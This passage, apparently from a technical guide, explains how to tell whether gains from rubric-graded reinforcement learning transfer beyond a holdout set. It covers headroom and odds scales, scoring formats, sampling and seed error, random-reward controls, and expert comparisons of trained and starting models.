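A developer should report both gains but shouldn't treat the difference or the ratio between them as the amount by which the holdout overstates the improvement. The same improvement can produce a large gain on one test and a small gain on another, because tests differ in difficulty and scoring, and chance affects every result. A safer way to estimate the overstatement is to change the features that the holdout shares with the training data, one at a time.

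### Points, headroom and odds

Subtracting an external gain from a held-out gain can mislead when the tests have different starting scores. Suppose training doubles a model's odds of passing every task (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing), both in the training dataset and elsewhere. If all the tasks in a test are equally hard, a holdout score of 50% would rise to 66.7%, while external benchmark scores of 10% and 95% would rise to 18.2% and 97.4%. The gains would be 16.7, 8.2 and 2.4 points. Although none of the holdout gain is pipeline-specific, a developer who subtracted each external gain from it would conclude that 8.5 or 14.3 points were.

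One way to adjust for this is to divide each gain by its headroom, the distance between the starting model's score and the maximum. On the CoreCraft holdout, the share of headroom gained was

$$\frac{36.76 - 25.37}{100 - 25.37} = \frac{11.39}{74.63} \approx 15\%$$

The table repeats this calculation for the external results of Mehta and colleagues and adds the factor by which the odds rose.

| Test | Starting score | Gain in points | Headroom | Share of headroom gained | Odds multiplied by |
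|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft holdout | 25.4% | 11.4 | 74.6 | 15% | 1.7 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 6.8 | 81.2 | 8% | 1.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 7.4 | 31.3 | 24% | 1.5 |
| BFCL Simple | 91.5% | 2.0 | 8.5 | 24% | 1.3 |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 4.5 | 9.0 | 50% | 2.1 |

Every external gain is smaller than the holdout gain in points, but only the Toolathlon gain is smaller as a share of headroom. By change in odds, BFCL Parallel improved more than the holdout, and the other three improved less.

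Comparing points assumes that a five-point gain means as much from a starting score of 90% as from 20%. Comparing shares of headroom assumes that training should fix the same fraction of failures on every test, although the last few failures on an easy test may be the hardest to fix. Comparing odds assumes that training multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on easy and hard tasks. The CoreCraft results can't show which assumption is closest to the truth.

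Headroom also depends on the highest score a model could reach. In the later run on office tasks, the model gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro from a starting score of 20.5%. That gain is 7% of the headroom if the maximum score is 100%. If 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and no model can pass them, the maximum is 70% and the gain is 12% of the headroom.

The choice of scale matters less when the gains rank in the same order on every scale. In the office-task run, the holdout gain was 19% of the headroom, while the largest external gain was 12%. The odds rose by a factor of 3.4 on the holdout and by at most 1.6 on the external benchmarks. Headroom therefore doesn't explain why the holdout gain was the largest, but chance might explain it.

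### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

Some tests report the share of criteria that answers meet, while others count only answers that meet every criterion. Suppose each prompt has 19 criteria and the model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The share of answers that meet all 19 is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Answers that meet all 19 |
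|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 99% | 83% |

Going from 80% to 90% adds 10 points to the first score and 12 to the second. Going from 90% to 95% adds 5 points to the first but 24 to the second.

The gains on ComplexConstraints and AdvancedIF are measured on different scales. On the ComplexConstraints holdout, the share of criteria met rose 15.5 points, from 57.9% to 73.4%. AdvancedIF rose 8.4 points, but it counts only perfect answers. ComplexConstraints prompts have about 19 criteria each, so if the criteria were independent, the share of perfect answers on the holdout would have risen only from almost zero to 0.3%. The AdvancedIF gain could therefore be the larger of the two on a common scale.

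Real criteria aren't independent, since a poor answer tends to fail several at once. With 19 criteria and an average of 95% met, the share of perfect answers could be anywhere from 5%, if every flawed answer fails exactly one criterion, to 95%, if every flawed answer fails them all. A developer therefore can't calculate the share of perfect answers from the average, or the reverse, but can calculate both from the judge's saved verdicts.

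The size of a gain also depends on how repeated attempts are scored. In CoreCraft's three runs of Toolathlon, the average score rose by 6.8 points, the share of tasks the model passed at least once rose by 5.6 points, and the share it passed every time rose by 8.3 points.

The program that reads the answers can change the measured gain. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied models that developers had trained on maths problems and then tested on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Many scoring programs look for the answer inside a LaTeX box, a format common in maths. The trained models used the box more often than the starting models, which usually stated their answers in ordinary text.

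Lyu rescored both models' saved outputs with a program that accepts either answer format. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so the change of format accounted for 82% of the original gain. When language models, rather than the program, read the answers, the share was 77%. A larger pair, trained with a different method, showed almost no such effect.

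Here the error inflates an external gain, so a developer who subtracted that gain from a held-out gain would underestimate how much the held-out gain overstates the model's improvement. The same check would help with the GPQA gains in the Los Alamos run, where it isn't clear whether the model improved at science or at stating its choice.

### Sampling error on a small holdout

In the office-task run, the model passed 4 of 40 holdout tasks before training and 11 after. For two unrelated samples of 40 tasks, the standard error of the gain would be

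$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{40} + \frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{40}} \approx 0.085$$

or 8.5 points. Two standard errors either side of 17.5 give a range of about 0.5 to 34.5 points. (This is a rough approximation with so few passes.)

The difference between two gains is even less certain than either gain. Toolathlon has 108 tasks, so its 9.6-point gain has an unpaired standard error of about 6 points. The measured holdout gain was 7.9 points larger, but the standard error of that difference is √(8.5² + 6²), or about 10 points, so the scores alone can't establish that the holdout gain was really larger.

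A transfer ratio, the external gain divided by the holdout gain, can be even less stable. Here it is 9.6/17.5, or 0.55. If the Toolathlon gain were exactly right and the holdout gain could be anywhere from 0.5 to 34.5, the ratio could range from 0.3 to 19. Lyu had a similar problem when calculating the share of each gain that came from format, and so added up the gains before dividing and left out comparisons without a clearly positive gain. This makes a ratio steadier, but doesn't make the two tests equally hard.

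Both models attempted the same 40 tasks, so comparing their results task by task would give a better estimate. The trained model passed seven more tasks overall, but it may have failed some that the starting model passed.

| Tasks newly passed | Tasks newly failed | Paired standard error | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 6.0 points | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 7.0 points | 3.9% |
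| 9 | 2 | 7.8 points | 6.5% |
| 11 | 4 | 9.3 points | 12% |

The last column assumes that training made no difference, so each changed result was equally likely to go either way. The evidence is quite strong in the top row and weak in the bottom row, though the reported scores would be the same. Mehta and colleagues say they lack the raw paired results needed to calculate confidence intervals for all their benchmarks.

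*Autorubric* (2026) shows why a paired test is useful even when most results are in the same direction. It describes a model trained with rubric rewards on part of a 402-prompt subset of AdvancedIF and tested on IFEval. Scores held steady or rose on eight of IFEval's nine instruction types, but a paired test gave p = 0.28, so a difference at least that large would be fairly common if training had no effect.

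Averaging several answers to each task also reduces noise. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a paired standard error of about 4 points with one answer per task and 1 to 2 points with averaging. A developer can also estimate the noise by comparing the starting model with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does, since any gain in that comparison must be noise.

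### Variation between training runs

These standard errors describe how one trained model's gain would vary with a different sample of tasks. They don't cover how a second model would score if the developer repeated the training with another random seed. Mehta and colleagues point out that they can't estimate this variation from their single run, and testing the same model on more tasks wouldn't help.

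Scores can vary widely between training runs that differ only in the random seed. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo 2, an open model, on generated arithmetic problems with correct rewards. The checkpoint started at 2.5%, and four such runs ended between 61.5% and 90.5%. This was a base model learning a narrow task, so rubric-graded runs may vary much less. The two identical medical runs that Yang and colleagues reported in *Rubric Dropout* differed by about three points.

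A lucky training run will probably raise the held-out and external scores together, in which case the difference between the two gains varies less from run to run than either gain does. To check this, the developer has to train several models and calculate the difference for each one. If the differences from three runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of their average is 3/√3, or about 1.7 points.

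### What a control run adds

The change in score after training includes every effect of the training, not only what the model learned from the rubrics. For example, the model may have learned to finish its answers within the length limit, which it could learn from almost any dataset. To help separate these effects, a control run starts from the same model and uses the same algorithm and number of steps, but with unrelated prompts or uninformative rewards.

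Suppose the nurses' developer runs both controls and tests all three models on the holdout and an external instruction-following benchmark.

| Training | Holdout gain | External gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' prompts and rubrics | 15 | 8 |
| Accountants' prompts and rubrics | 4 | 5 |
| Nurses' prompts, random rewards | 1 | 2 |

Compared with the accountants' data, the nurses' data added 11 points on the holdout but only 3 on the external benchmark. Both differences are between models that started from the same score on the same test, which avoids the headroom problem within that test. The other 5 points gained on the external benchmark are still an improvement, but the developer can't attribute them to the nurses' data.

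The random-reward control became prominent after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) published *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using randomly assigned rewards, and its score on the maths benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Without the control, a developer might have credited the correct rewards with all 29.1 points. Random rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

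Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability relative to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, but a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Training could therefore strengthen habits the model already had, such as writing its reasoning as code. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to more than 90%, and these answers were more often correct.

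Later studies disagree about the cause. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues blame contamination. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it exactly reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the effect to memorised answers.

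But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that clipping provides too weak a signal to explain the gains. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that the rewards could reinforce.

Mao and colleagues also found gains on generated problems, which the model can't have memorised from a benchmark. Random rewards raised one OLMo 2 checkpoint's score by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, mostly because four of the runs were very successful. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes the question as open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

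The finding most relevant to rubric-graded data is that the effect of random rewards on maths scores varied with the range of training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on either 100 maths prompts or 10,000 varied chat prompts. The maths prompts raised its maths scores, while the chat prompts barely changed its score on one maths benchmark and lowered it on another. OLMo 3's score on grade-school maths fell from 86% to about 32% even with the narrow set of maths prompts.

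Rubric-graded datasets are often varied, so random rewards might produce little gain on them, but these studies didn't use rubrics. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as diagnostic controls. They take less compute than ordinary training because they need no judge.

A developer could also shuffle the rubrics, so the judge scores each answer against another prompt's criteria. An answer would then earn credit mainly for things that many rubrics reward, such as a line about emergency care. If most of the held-out gain remains after shuffling, the model has probably learned general habits more than how to answer each prompt.

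### Measuring the overstatement step by step

A developer can measure the pipeline-specific gain more directly by removing the shared features one after another. The table shows this for Model Y from the earlier example, whose 15-point holdout gain included 3 points of skill.

| Test | Gain | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Random holdout, training judge | 15 | |
| Same answers, unrelated reference judges | 10 | 5, from fitting the judge |
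| Prompts by new authors, reference judges | 6 | 4, from fitting the authors |
| Prompts by new authors on new templates, reference judges | 3 | 3, from fitting the templates |
| Similar tasks and rubrics from an outside team, reference judges | 3 | 0, from shared guidelines and rubric conventions |

Both the starting and trained models need a score in every row. One training run is enough if the developer sets aside the authors and templates before training. The first two rows use the same answers, so the developer can measure the drop between them precisely.

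Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above, so the developer counts points that depend on two features together, such as a template and a judge, only once. The order of the rows determines which feature those points are attributed to, but it doesn't change the total drop.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges from different model families rated the answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the rubric, because the score on the training rubric was bound to rise. This is useful for checking the direction of the change, but it replaces the judge, the rubric and the scale together, so it can't show how many points of the gain came from fitting the judge.

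From the third row on, the prompts also change, and the new ones may be harder. A developer who can do two training runs can correct for this by dividing the prompt authors into two groups and training one copy of the model on each group's prompts. Both copies then answer unseen prompts from both groups, and the reference judges score the answers.

| Training data | Gain on Group 1's prompts | Gain on Group 2's prompts |
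|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Group 2 | 7 | 10 |

The first copy alone gives an estimated author effect of 11 − 6 = 5 points, and the second gives 10 − 7 = 3. Comparing the two copies on the same prompts gives 4 points for both groups (11 − 7 for Group 1 and 10 − 6 for Group 2), because prompt difficulty cancels out.

External benchmarks on other kinds of work come last. The developer should report each one with its starting score, scoring rule, standard error and control result, but shouldn't subtract its gain from the last row of the stepwise table, because the task and the scale have both changed. No developer reported the whole sequence for any of the four main runs. Where a language model graded the holdout and the developers saved both models' answers, they could still complete the table's second row without new training.

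## What does an external gain prove, and what does its absence prove?

An external gain too large to be due to chance proves that training raised the model's score on tasks the dataset's makers didn't produce. It doesn't prove that the model reasons better, because the model may just be working longer, making fewer invalid tool calls, or giving fuller answers in a tidier format. The absence of a gain is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned something narrow, or the benchmark may not detect what it learned.

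### Other reasons a score can rise

In the CoreCraft run, the model averaged 33.2 turns per Toolathlon task after training, up from 27.9. Mehta and colleagues suggest that it explored more thoroughly and made extra tool calls to check its work. But the average doesn't show how the model used the extra turns, and the starting model may simply have given up too early. A developer could test this by telling the starting model to continue whenever it stops early, then measuring how much of the 6.8-point gain this reproduces.

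Not every gain from reinforcement learning comes from the model working longer. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in five text-based environments. In one of them, a simulated grid world called BabyAI, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 61.6% to 87.3% while its average number of turns fell from 10.76 to 4.19. But the model had trained in BabyAI, so this result doesn't show how long it would work on unfamiliar tasks.

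In the office-task run, the minimum reward for effort may have made the model more inclined to attempt and finish tasks. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a model without this minimum, so they can't say how much of the external gain came from it. The minimum reward could explain part of the rise from zero on Toolathlon's office tasks. It explains the gains on the finance tasks (25.0% to 35.1%) and the shopping tasks (50.0% to 61.5%) less convincingly, because the starting model already completed many of those tasks.

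The mixed results on BFCL-V4 may have a similar cause. Scores fell slightly in two categories. One of them, Hallucination, includes requests that none of the available functions can handle, so the model should make no call. A model that had learned to call tools more readily would lose points there while gaining them on long tasks. Mehta and colleagues give no figures or error margins for the two declines, so these may be noise.

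The external gain could also come from the model learning to make valid tool calls. During training, the model sometimes repeated a malformed call, such as one that passed text where a tool required a number, until it ran out of context. Learning to avoid this would help on almost any benchmark that uses tools.

A developer can check for each of these changes separately.

| What may have changed | How to check |
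|---|---|
| The model works for longer | Tell the starting model to continue when it stops early |
| It attempts and finishes more tasks | Count abandoned runs and missing answers for both models |
| It makes fewer invalid tool calls | Count rejected calls, or repair them automatically for both models |
| Its answers have a tidier format | Rescore both models with a program that accepts other formats |
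| Its answers are fuller | Set the same length limit for both models |

### Do such changes count as transfer?

For a user who wants tasks done, an agent that used to abandon a spreadsheet halfway and now completes it is more useful, even if it reasons no better. But learning a format that only the scoring program needs, such as the LaTeX boxes in Lyu's study, doesn't help that user, because a person would have understood the original answer.

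A claim about reasoning needs more evidence. A model's pass rate is the product of two shares:

$$\text{pass rate} = \text{share of tasks finished} \times \text{share of finished tasks that are correct}$$

Suppose the starting model finishes 60 of 100 tasks and gets 30 right, while the trained model finishes the same 60 plus 30 more and gets 45 right. The user gets 15 more correct results, but this 15-point gain doesn't show better reasoning, because both models are right on half of the tasks they finish. The trained model may still reason better, since the 30 extra tasks may be harder than the rest. Comparing the two models on the 60 tasks that both finished would be fairer.

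The distinction also matters to a firm deciding whether to buy training data. If instructing the model to keep working produces most of the same gain, the firm can get that much almost for free.

### Comparing behaviour on the same tasks

Mehta and colleagues compared the starting and trained models' attempts at the same tasks, with the same prompts, tools and software, to find out what had changed in the office-task run. They concentrated on tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model passed, taken from the holdout, Toolathlon, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2. Claude Opus 4.8 traced each failure to a point where the two attempts diverged, and the researchers checked its reports against the raw records.

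They sorted the differences into four groups: setting the right goal, keeping track of relevant information, sticking to the original requirements while fixing a problem, and checking the result. In one Toolathlon task, the starting model inverted the ratio for a shop's conversion rate and got rates above 100%, while the trained model worked out the order of events and divided correctly. In a holdout task, the starting model wrote a partial catalogue of 44 books, reread the file and reported that the catalogue was complete. The trained model compared two views of the source workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.

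They also calculated five simple measures for 731 pairs of attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

| Measure | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of commands that only read or search files | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Share of retrieved text already seen in the same run | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average number of files changed that the reference solution also changes | 2.69 | 3.08 |
| Average number of lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
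| Runs that contain a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |

The last row is the most striking, because the training tasks included no software engineering and nothing in the reward referred to testing. A formal test here means a command that starts a standard test program. The model may still have learned to run such tests by imitating its teacher, Kimi K2.6.

The share of runs with a formal test rose by 35.8 points, or about 262 of the 731 runs, but the SWE-Bench Pro score rose by only 5.8 points, or about 42 tasks if the score covers the same set. Most of the additional testing therefore didn't turn a failure into a pass. A developer could find out whether testing helps at all by instructing the starting model to run tests and seeing whether its score rises.

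The fall in added lines is harder to interpret. Mehta and colleagues point out that a smaller change to the code isn't necessarily better, and an average can depend on a few extreme cases. If one in ten of the starting model's runs left 3,000 lines of unneeded files in its solution, those files would account for nearly all of the 304-line difference.

Mehta and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They developed the four groups while reading the attempts, to help interpret them, and say the patterns don't establish what caused the transfer. The choice of attempts is also a limitation, because someone who reads mainly failures that became passes will mostly find improvements and may miss bad habits that turned passes into failures. The five measures avoid this problem by covering all 731 pairs, but they describe only software tasks. In a stronger test, people would label a random sample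 of attempts using categories fixed in advance, without knowing which model produced each attempt.

### A test by human experts

Human readers can judge whether answers have improved in ways that matter to them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. One language model extracted research goals from published papers and wrote criteria for each goal, and a second model selected the ten best criteria for each. During training, a frozen copy of the starting model judged the plans, using the rubric and a reference solution. Plans longer than 750 words incurred a penalty because training had made plans much longer in early runs.

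Goel and colleagues trained the machine-learning version of the model on 6,872 goals, then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the starting model's on 100 test goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes allotted per judgement, and gave their preferences before seeing the rubric. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% ± 5.3% of judgements. All three preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the starting model's on two.

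| Question to the experts | Judgements favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would probably lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The length limit makes it unlikely that the trained model won just by writing more. But its plans were more complicated, and Goel and colleagues found that the training judge assessed cost and effort poorly. They also say that training may have drawn out an ability the model already had, which is still an improvement for a user.

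The experts replaced both the judge and the rubric, so their preference is good evidence that the gain didn't come only from the training judge's errors. But the same process produced the training and test goals, so the result isn't evidence that the gain transfers to goals from another pipeline.

After stating their preferences, the experts also graded the plans against the rubrics. They were instructed to be strict and mark a criterion as unmet if the plan had any relevant weakness, but they still marked 73.8% of criteria as met for the starting model and 79.8% for the trained model. Three larger language models were far stricter. When most experts marked a criterion as unmet, each model agreed at least 89% of the time. When most experts marked it as met, the models agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. The experts may have given credit for addressing a requirement imperfectly, so human grading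 isn't necessarily stricter than model grading.

This difference barely affects the gain. The experts' grades rose by 6.0 points, and the three models' average score on the full set of 685 machine-learning test goals rose by 5.8 points, from 25.6% to 31.4%.

Goel and colleagues also trained models on goals from medical papers and from preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) in eight subjects, including physics and economics. The table shows the gains in points, averaged over the same three language-model judges.

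| Training goals | Machine-learning test | Preprint test | Medical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | +5.8 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Medicine | +4.2 | +4.7 | +5.4 |
| Preprints | unclear | +3.2 | +1.3 |

(The preprint model's published scores on the machine-learning test are identical to its scores on the preprint test for all three judges, which is probably a copying error.)

The model trained on medical data did better on preprints than the model trained on preprints. This suggests it learned something general about writing research plans. But all three datasets share a template and guidelines, and the same language model generated their rubrics, so the result shows transfer between subjects, not between pipelines.

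Experts compared plans only for machine-learning goals, and the language models disagreed when they compared medical plans without rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the medically trained model's plan for only 28.5% of medical goals, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 60.7% and 69.1%. Claude agreed with the experts' majority only half the time on machine-learning goals, so its preference is weak evidence against the medical model. Still, someone who wants to use that model should ask medical researchers to compare the plans.

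### When an external benchmark shows no gain

Suppose the nurses' model gains 15 points on its holdout and nothing on an external benchmark. The model may have learned only patterns specific to its dataset, but several other explanations could also account for the result.

A benchmark may show no gain because it is too distant from the training data. Training on medical advice is unlikely to improve a model's Latin, so an unchanged Latin score doesn't rule out better advice on medical questions written by other people.

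A benchmark can also be too hard to show a gain. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, wanted to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment and test it in three others, but before training the model scored near zero in two of the four, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Raising its accuracy per step to 60% gives about six successes in a thousand, which a test of 100 tasks would probably miss.

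Liu and colleagues therefore gave the model some initial training before measuring transfer. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning brought its WebShop score to 34.4%. Its SciWorld score stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations. This makes the test usable but changes what it measures, because they also found that such initial training weakened generalisation to environments it didn't cover. Giving partial credit for completed steps is a less intrusive fix where the benchmark allows it.

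On a saturated benchmark, the starting model has little room to improve, as with BFCL Simple in the CoreCraft run. RIFL's model started at 89.9% on IFEval, so its gain of 0.1 points is little evidence about whether its instruction-following improved.

A small benchmark may miss a real gain by chance. Suppose the true gain is 5 points, training changes the result on 20% of tasks, and a developer counts a gain only when it exceeds two standard errors. The developer will detect the gain about 19% of the time with 100 tasks and about 94% of the time with 1,000. If the measured gain on the smaller test is zero, the result is compatible with anything from a 9-point loss to a 9-point gain. Developers should report that range, because readers may take "no significant gain" as evidence that nothing changed.

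An average change of zero can also result from a gain and a loss that cancel out. For example, the model may give better advice but stop stating its answer in the format the scoring program expects. Scoring each category separately and checking the tasks whose results changed would help reveal this.

### Using benchmarks at graded distances

To tell narrow learning from an insensitive test, researchers need to use several benchmarks at different distances from the training data and check that each can detect an improvement. Xi and colleagues did both. They divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the easy tasks, and tested it on both. They also trained models on all the tasks in one environment and tested them in the other four.

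| Training environment | Easy tasks, same environment | Hard tasks, same environment | Average of the other four environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +44.0 | +60.1 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with web search) | +6.2 | +10.7 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +51.3 | +31.4 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | +55.0 | +68.3 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +15.1 | +28.2 | −3.2 |

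The gains extended to harder tasks in the same environment, so the models hadn't just learned to solve easy ones. The gains mostly shrank in other environments, which differed in background knowledge, observations and available actions. Every environment showed a clear gain when a model trained in it, so an insensitive test can't explain the smaller gains elsewhere. For example, WebShop scores rose by 58 points after training in WebShop but fell by 18 after training in BabyAI. The rewards in this study came from the environments, not from rubrics, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to rubric-graded data.

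*Breaking Barriers* shows why the sensitivity check matters. Its survey of 18 publicly available models found that they gained an average of 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost an average of 3.2 points elsewhere. Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11.1 points on maths and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on benchmarks in areas such as law, medicine and finance. The learning seems to extend only to similar tasks.

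But the researchers also trained a model on 40,000 questions from subjects other than maths and code, and it got significantly worse on the same law, medicine and finance benchmarks. They suggest that these subjects have too little in common for training on one to help with another. Their experiment therefore never showed that relevant training can raise scores on those benchmarks, so the lack of a gain after maths training is weaker evidence of narrow learning than it first appears.

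For the nurses' model, three external tests might produce any of these patterns.

| Injury questions from another team | Medication questions | Tax letters | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gain | gain | no gain | The model improved at medical advice but not at professional writing in general |
| gain | no gain | no gain | It improved mainly at injury questions, if the medication test can register a gain |
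| no gain | gain | gain | The injury test is probably saturated, too hard or too small |
| no gain | no gain | no gain | The holdout gain was mostly pipeline-specific, or none of the tests is sensitive enough |

To check a test's sensitivity, the developer can run a model known to be better at the work, such as a larger model from the same family. If that model scores no higher than the starting model, the test probably can't detect a smaller improvement. A score 20 points higher would show that the test can detect at least large improvements. Training a copy of the model directly on similar tasks is a closer check but requires more resources.

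A ranking of tests by their apparent distance from the training data may be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, improved results on SciWorld's laboratory tasks more than training on ALFWorld, although ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like laboratory work. They link this to how much information the agent had to process and how far ahead it had to plan. That explanation is tentative because the study used only four environments, but the example shows that a test can look close to the training data and still require different skills.
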